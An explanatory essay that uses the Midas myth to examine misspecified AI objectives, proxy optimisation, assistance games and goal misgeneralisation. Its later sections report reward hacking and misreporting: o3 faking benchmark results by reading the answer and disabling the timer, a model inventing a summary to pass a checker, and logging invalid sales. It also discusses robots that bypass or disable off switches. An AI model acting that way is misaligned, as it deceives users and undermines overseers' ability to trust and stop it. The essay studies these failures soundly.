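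Russell's "relatives" are weaker evidence that he drew on Hawthorne. Hawthorne's Midas turns his one daughter, Marygold, to gold, and Russell never singles out a daughter in these versions. He may have been generalising from a half-remembered Marygold, but he could equally have worked out for himself that a man who turns everything he touches to gold will eventually touch his family.

The death in Russell's 2017 version can't come from Hawthorne, whose king is cured before he can starve. Aristotle's Midas does starve, but Russell could have inferred the death himself, since a man who can't eat will die. Hawthorne is therefore at most one source for Russell's version, which also includes a loss that isn't in Ovid or Aristotle. The versions from DeepMind and from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could have been written without Hawthorne.

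The researchers did not settle on a standard version of the story either. Hadfield-Menell included Midas's daughter in 2017 but left her out in 2020. The later paper is about a person whose own incomplete objective makes them worse off, and a king who starves because he can't eat his dinner is enough to illustrate that.

### What the daughter adds

When only the food turns to gold, Midas alone suffers for his mistake, and a reader may pity him or think he deserves it. When his daughter turns to gold too, the wish harms someone who did not make it and was not asked about it. Her position is closer to that of most people affected by a machine whose objective someone else wrote.

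Russell gives a comic example of this later in his TED talk. A man learns that he has his anniversary dinner and a meeting with the secretary-general on the same evening. His digital assistant tells him not to worry, because it has arranged to delay the secretary-general's plane. The man keeps his dinner date, but the delay inconveniences someone who never used the assistant.

The daughter's transformation also rules out the possibility that Midas only made a poor bargain. When Hawthorne's king looks at his ruined breakfast, he decides that the golden touch is still worth more. He may be foolish, but a man who is not yet very hungry could sincerely prefer gold to trout. Midas would never have agreed to exchange Marygold for gold, and he would have said so if the stranger had asked him.

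In his TED talk, Russell describes a robot that has to feed hungry children, finds the fridge empty and cooks the cat, because it hasn't learned that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. He expects the family to mind so much that one such dinner would end the domestic robot industry. Disney's Midas, by contrast, never mourns his golden cat.

The daughter has a drawback as an illustration, because she is so obviously precious that a listener may conclude sensible engineers would never forget her. Wiener, though, wrote that when people use a war game to program a nuclear campaign, many will overlook the consequences, ask for the £200 and "forget to mention that the son should survive".

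## How well the parable describes AI failures

Leaving something out of a wish does no harm if whoever grants the wish happens to leave that thing alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* opens with Midas starving and gives conditions under which an omission is certain to be ruinous.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" describes the world as a list of attributes and assumes that a person would like more of every one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point she can have more of one attribute only by giving up some of another. She can't write down everything she cares about, so she gives a robot a proxy that covers only some of the attributes. The robot then maximizes the proxy by sacrificing the attributes it leaves out.

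### Twelve units of gold, food and daughter

Suppose gold, food and Marygold share 12 units of resources, an invented number, with Marygold's units standing for the care and safety she gets. Midas's true utility, which measures how well things are going by everything he cares about, is ln g + ln f + ln d, where g, f and d are the three shares. The logarithm makes each extra unit of anything worth less than the last and running out of anything catastrophic. Midas's wish mentions only gold, and the extra units for gold come equally from food and Marygold.

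| Gold | Food | Marygold | Midas's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.16 |
| 8.15 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 3.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2.30 |
| 11.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.14 |

Midas starts short of gold, so the wish helps him at first, and anyone who checked on him at 3 units of gold would have called it a success. His utility peaks when each share reaches 4 units. It returns to its starting level at a little over 8 units of gold and falls without limit as gold approaches 12.

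Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result under two conditions. Roughly, any change to the world must become either impossible or bad for the person if the robot pushes it far enough, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall very low. A robot that optimizes a fixed proxy that leaves something out will then eventually drive the person's utility below any given level, regardless of which attributes she included or what method the robot uses.

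The condition about falling low matters in Midas's case. If a cook and a nurse could guarantee food and Marygold 3 units each, gold would stop at 6 and Midas would end with a utility of 3.99, higher than when he started. The proof also assumes a robot that keeps optimising for as long as it can, which fits the golden touch but is a poorer fit for a program that runs for an hour and stops.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, the total eventually falls below its starting level.

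Letting the person revise the proxy helps only with the right kind of robot. If the robot might destroy a great deal of something unmentioned for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up unmentioned things only when the proxy gains from it. They also assume that it changes the world slowly relative to the person's reaction time. She can then keep pointing it at whatever matters most to her at the moment, and each step will leave her better off until her leading concerns matter equally. If the robot can also keep everything unmentioned unchanged, repeated revisions lead to the best state available. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that such a robot is hard to build, since it would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down.

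With the invented numbers, Midas was right to ask for gold, because at the start a little more gold is worth more than five times as much to him as the same amount of food. Once he has 4 units of each, they are worth the same and he should stop. His mistake was to make the request permanent, although Hawthorne's king, whose cellar was already full of gold, had probably passed 4 units before he made his wish.

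Hawthorne's Midas couldn't change his wish until the stranger came back. A finger that turned gold back into what it had been, like the one Periwinkle wants, would have helped him more than the off switch in this model, which stops the robot but doesn't restore anything it has used up.

### A machine that asks

Revising the proxy still requires a person to notice what is going wrong. Russell would rather have the machine share that work. In his interview with Conn, he described a request as evidence of what someone wants but "not ground truth". A machine that took this view would treat "everything I touch" as a strong hint that Midas likes gold, but would leave open whether he wants his trout turned to gold.

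*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gave this idea a mathematical form, now called an *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world, and both are scored by the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a range of possible preferences and narrows it by watching what she does. Because the robot aims to satisfy the person's preferences, if it sees her drink coffee every morning, it learns to make coffee for her rather than to want coffee itself.

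The person also has a reason to teach. In the paper's office-supplies example, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples. A robot that knew nothing else about her tastes would conclude that she preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth about 46 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot learns that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By this standard, Midas taught the stranger very badly, because his wish showed that he liked gold but not how much he liked anything else.

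The same Berkeley group then used an assistance game to study whether a robot would let someone turn it off. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* explains the result with a robot, Robbie, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10. Doing nothing is worth 0, so Robbie expects booking the room to be better for her than doing nothing, but it could also tell her the plan and let her stop it.

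If every value in that range is equally likely, there is a 60 per cent chance that Harriet will want the room, in which case it will be worth 30 to her on average. Otherwise she stops Robbie and loses nothing. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, which is more than 10. Robbie leaves the off switch alone because Harriet will use it only when doing so is good for her.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that this holds generally. A robot never loses by deferring to a person who makes the right choice, and it strictly gains if it thinks its plan might be either good or bad for her. A robot that is certain what she wants gains nothing by deferring, and it does better to bypass her if it expects her to choose badly.

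The proof assumes that the person can judge the plan. The paper's counterexample is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. When the model allows for human error, a confident robot with an unreliable owner stops deferring to her. It goes ahead if it expects the plan to be good for her and shuts itself down if it expects the plan to be bad. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that a robot that is certain will disable the switch when people reason imperfectly.

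Hawthorne's Midas is closer to the toddler than to Harriet. Before granting the wish, the stranger asks Midas whether he is sure it will satisfy him. In the terms of the game, the stranger announces his plan and hands over the switch, and Midas lets him proceed. Asking fails because the stranger doesn't mention any consequences, so Midas, who is thinking about gold, has to come up with them himself.

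Russell's robot does better because it names food, drink and relatives, but to ask about those it must already know most of what Midas cares about. A robot with no idea what people care about would also have to ask about the bedposts and the curtain tassels, and Midas would lose patience long before it asked about his daughter. In an essay for Edge, Russell argued that machines could learn human values from the enormous record of what people have written and filmed. He imagined them talking with us at length and exploring our literature before taking any serious action.

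AI companies have since adopted something like the first half of this remedy. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a revised description of how the company wants its models to behave. Under the revision, models should serve what people value, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that. The word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions such as Midas's wish. The revised document also has a section on reading context, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as covering how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people intend. However, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version close to the old one in philosophy and in practice. The document also describes how OpenAI hopes its models will behave, and they don't always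 behave that way.

### Would a clever machine misread the wish?

In his 2019 essay, Pinker argues that the Midas scenario is self-refuting because it requires people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine must also be able to work out how to "transmute elements" and yet misunderstand a sentence. He says that intelligence includes the ability to choose actions that balance conflicting goals and to interpret what a speaker intends, so engineers couldn't build an intelligent machine and forget to include that ability.

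Some older failures do resemble the stupidity he finds implausible. Krakovna and colleagues describe a program that controlled a boat in a racing game and earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It went in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race. The program had no concept of a race, so it can't be said to have ignored what its designers meant.

Hawthorne's stranger understands Midas perfectly well and grants the wish anyway. Understanding what someone wants is a separate ability from acting on it, and engineers train for the second imperfectly. Much of the training of recent AI models uses *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores highly. If a shortcut scores highly, training strengthens it, even in a model that could explain why nobody wanted it.

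METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a clear case. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system compared the program's output with a correct answer and measured how long it took. o3's code searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the timing so that it appeared to finish almost instantly. When METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

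Better wording did little to help. On another task, METR tested different added instructions, such as to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to exploit the scoring, and ran each version 20 times. Most runs still included a plan to cheat. When METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

These rates aren't typical of everything o3 does. Across one large set of software tasks, METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs. The rate was more than 43 times as high on another set, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function there. On some tasks o3 claimed afterwards that it had done what the user wanted, and METR acknowledges that a model may sometimes treat a test as a game in which any trick is fair. None of this is enough to show that o3 simply misread the graphics-chip task.

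There is also direct evidence that training contributes. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something nobody intended. In one, the model had to complete several written tasks, but the file for one was empty. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

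The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often, by 32 to 170 per cent. The increase was much larger on coding tasks than on the others, perhaps because so much of the training involves code. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from specific tricks learned in training and how much from a general style of reasoning that leads to tricks.

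Pinker's point about testing holds up better than his point about understanding. METR tested an early version of o3 and found the cheating before OpenAI released the model. But METR saw similar behaviour in the released version, so finding the fault hadn't been enough to fix it. Tests can also give false reassurance. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models on text versions of some simple safety puzzles, and models appeared to accept interruption safely when they had only misunderstood the puzzle.

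Still, today's models support much of what Pinker says. They understand intentions far better than the boat program did, and a model that can write working code can foresee that the golden touch would make Midas's breakfast inedible. Many models also behave well. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on tasks that involve software tools, recorded no cheating by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5, although DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9 per cent of the time. METR called the cheating it had seen relatively benign, because the models did it openly and the resulting programs failed in obvious ways.

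Instructions can work, too. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models exactly which trick to avoid, cheating almost disappeared in a setting where the models had been logging invalid sales to reach a quota. It fell much less in the coding tasks. They also point out that they knew which tricks to forbid, whereas someone using a model for real work usually won't. Midas could have excluded his daughter from his wish, but he didn't foresee the need.

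### Goals that nobody stated

Midas gets what he wished for, but a trained system may learn a goal that nobody stated and pursue it in new situations, even when its training objective was correct. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralization in 2022 with a video game in which a character runs through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program still jumped over the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. They had rewarded it for getting the coin, but running right had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing had taught it to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

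The equivalent for Midas would be a touch that produced real gold while he tested it on twigs and apples, then turned out to make things yellow rather than gold. Even a flawlessly worded wish, with exceptions for food, drink and family, wouldn't have helped him.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's central worry is that developers who train an AI system for good behaviour may get one that behaves well in training for reasons of its own, then pursues strange goals once it has other options. They argue by analogy with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes and produced people who like sweet things, and who went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.

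If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, Russell's remedy comes too late, because an assistance game begins with a robot whose only aim is to satisfy a person's preferences. They doubt that anyone knows how to give a powerful system that aim, or any other chosen aim, by current methods. The comparison with evolution is inconclusive, because developers can deliberately inspect, test and retrain a model, which natural selection could not do. But the coin-running program shows that a correct objective isn't enough.

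### If Midas meant what he said

The philosopher Katalin Balog argues that the myth is about insatiable wanting more than about bad wording. Hawthorne's cellar scene supports her, because no amount of gold that Midas could imagine was enough. A more careful wish that kept his food and family safe would have left him as dissatisfied as before. The twelve-unit example avoids this difficulty by assuming that Midas has settled preferences and that, unlike a man who always wants more, he gets less pleasure from each extra piece of gold than from the last.

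A machine that learns preferences from behaviour could misjudge Hawthorne's Midas. If it watched him lock himself in with his coins day after day, it might reasonably infer that he loved them best. Russell told Quanta Magazine that people act so irrationally that it could be very hard for a machine to reconstruct what they really prefer, and that their preferences also change. He suggests that machines might learn which kinds of change people would accept. At sunrise Midas would have refused any cure for wanting gold, but before the morning was over he was begging for one, so the machine would also have to decide which of these to treat as his real preference.
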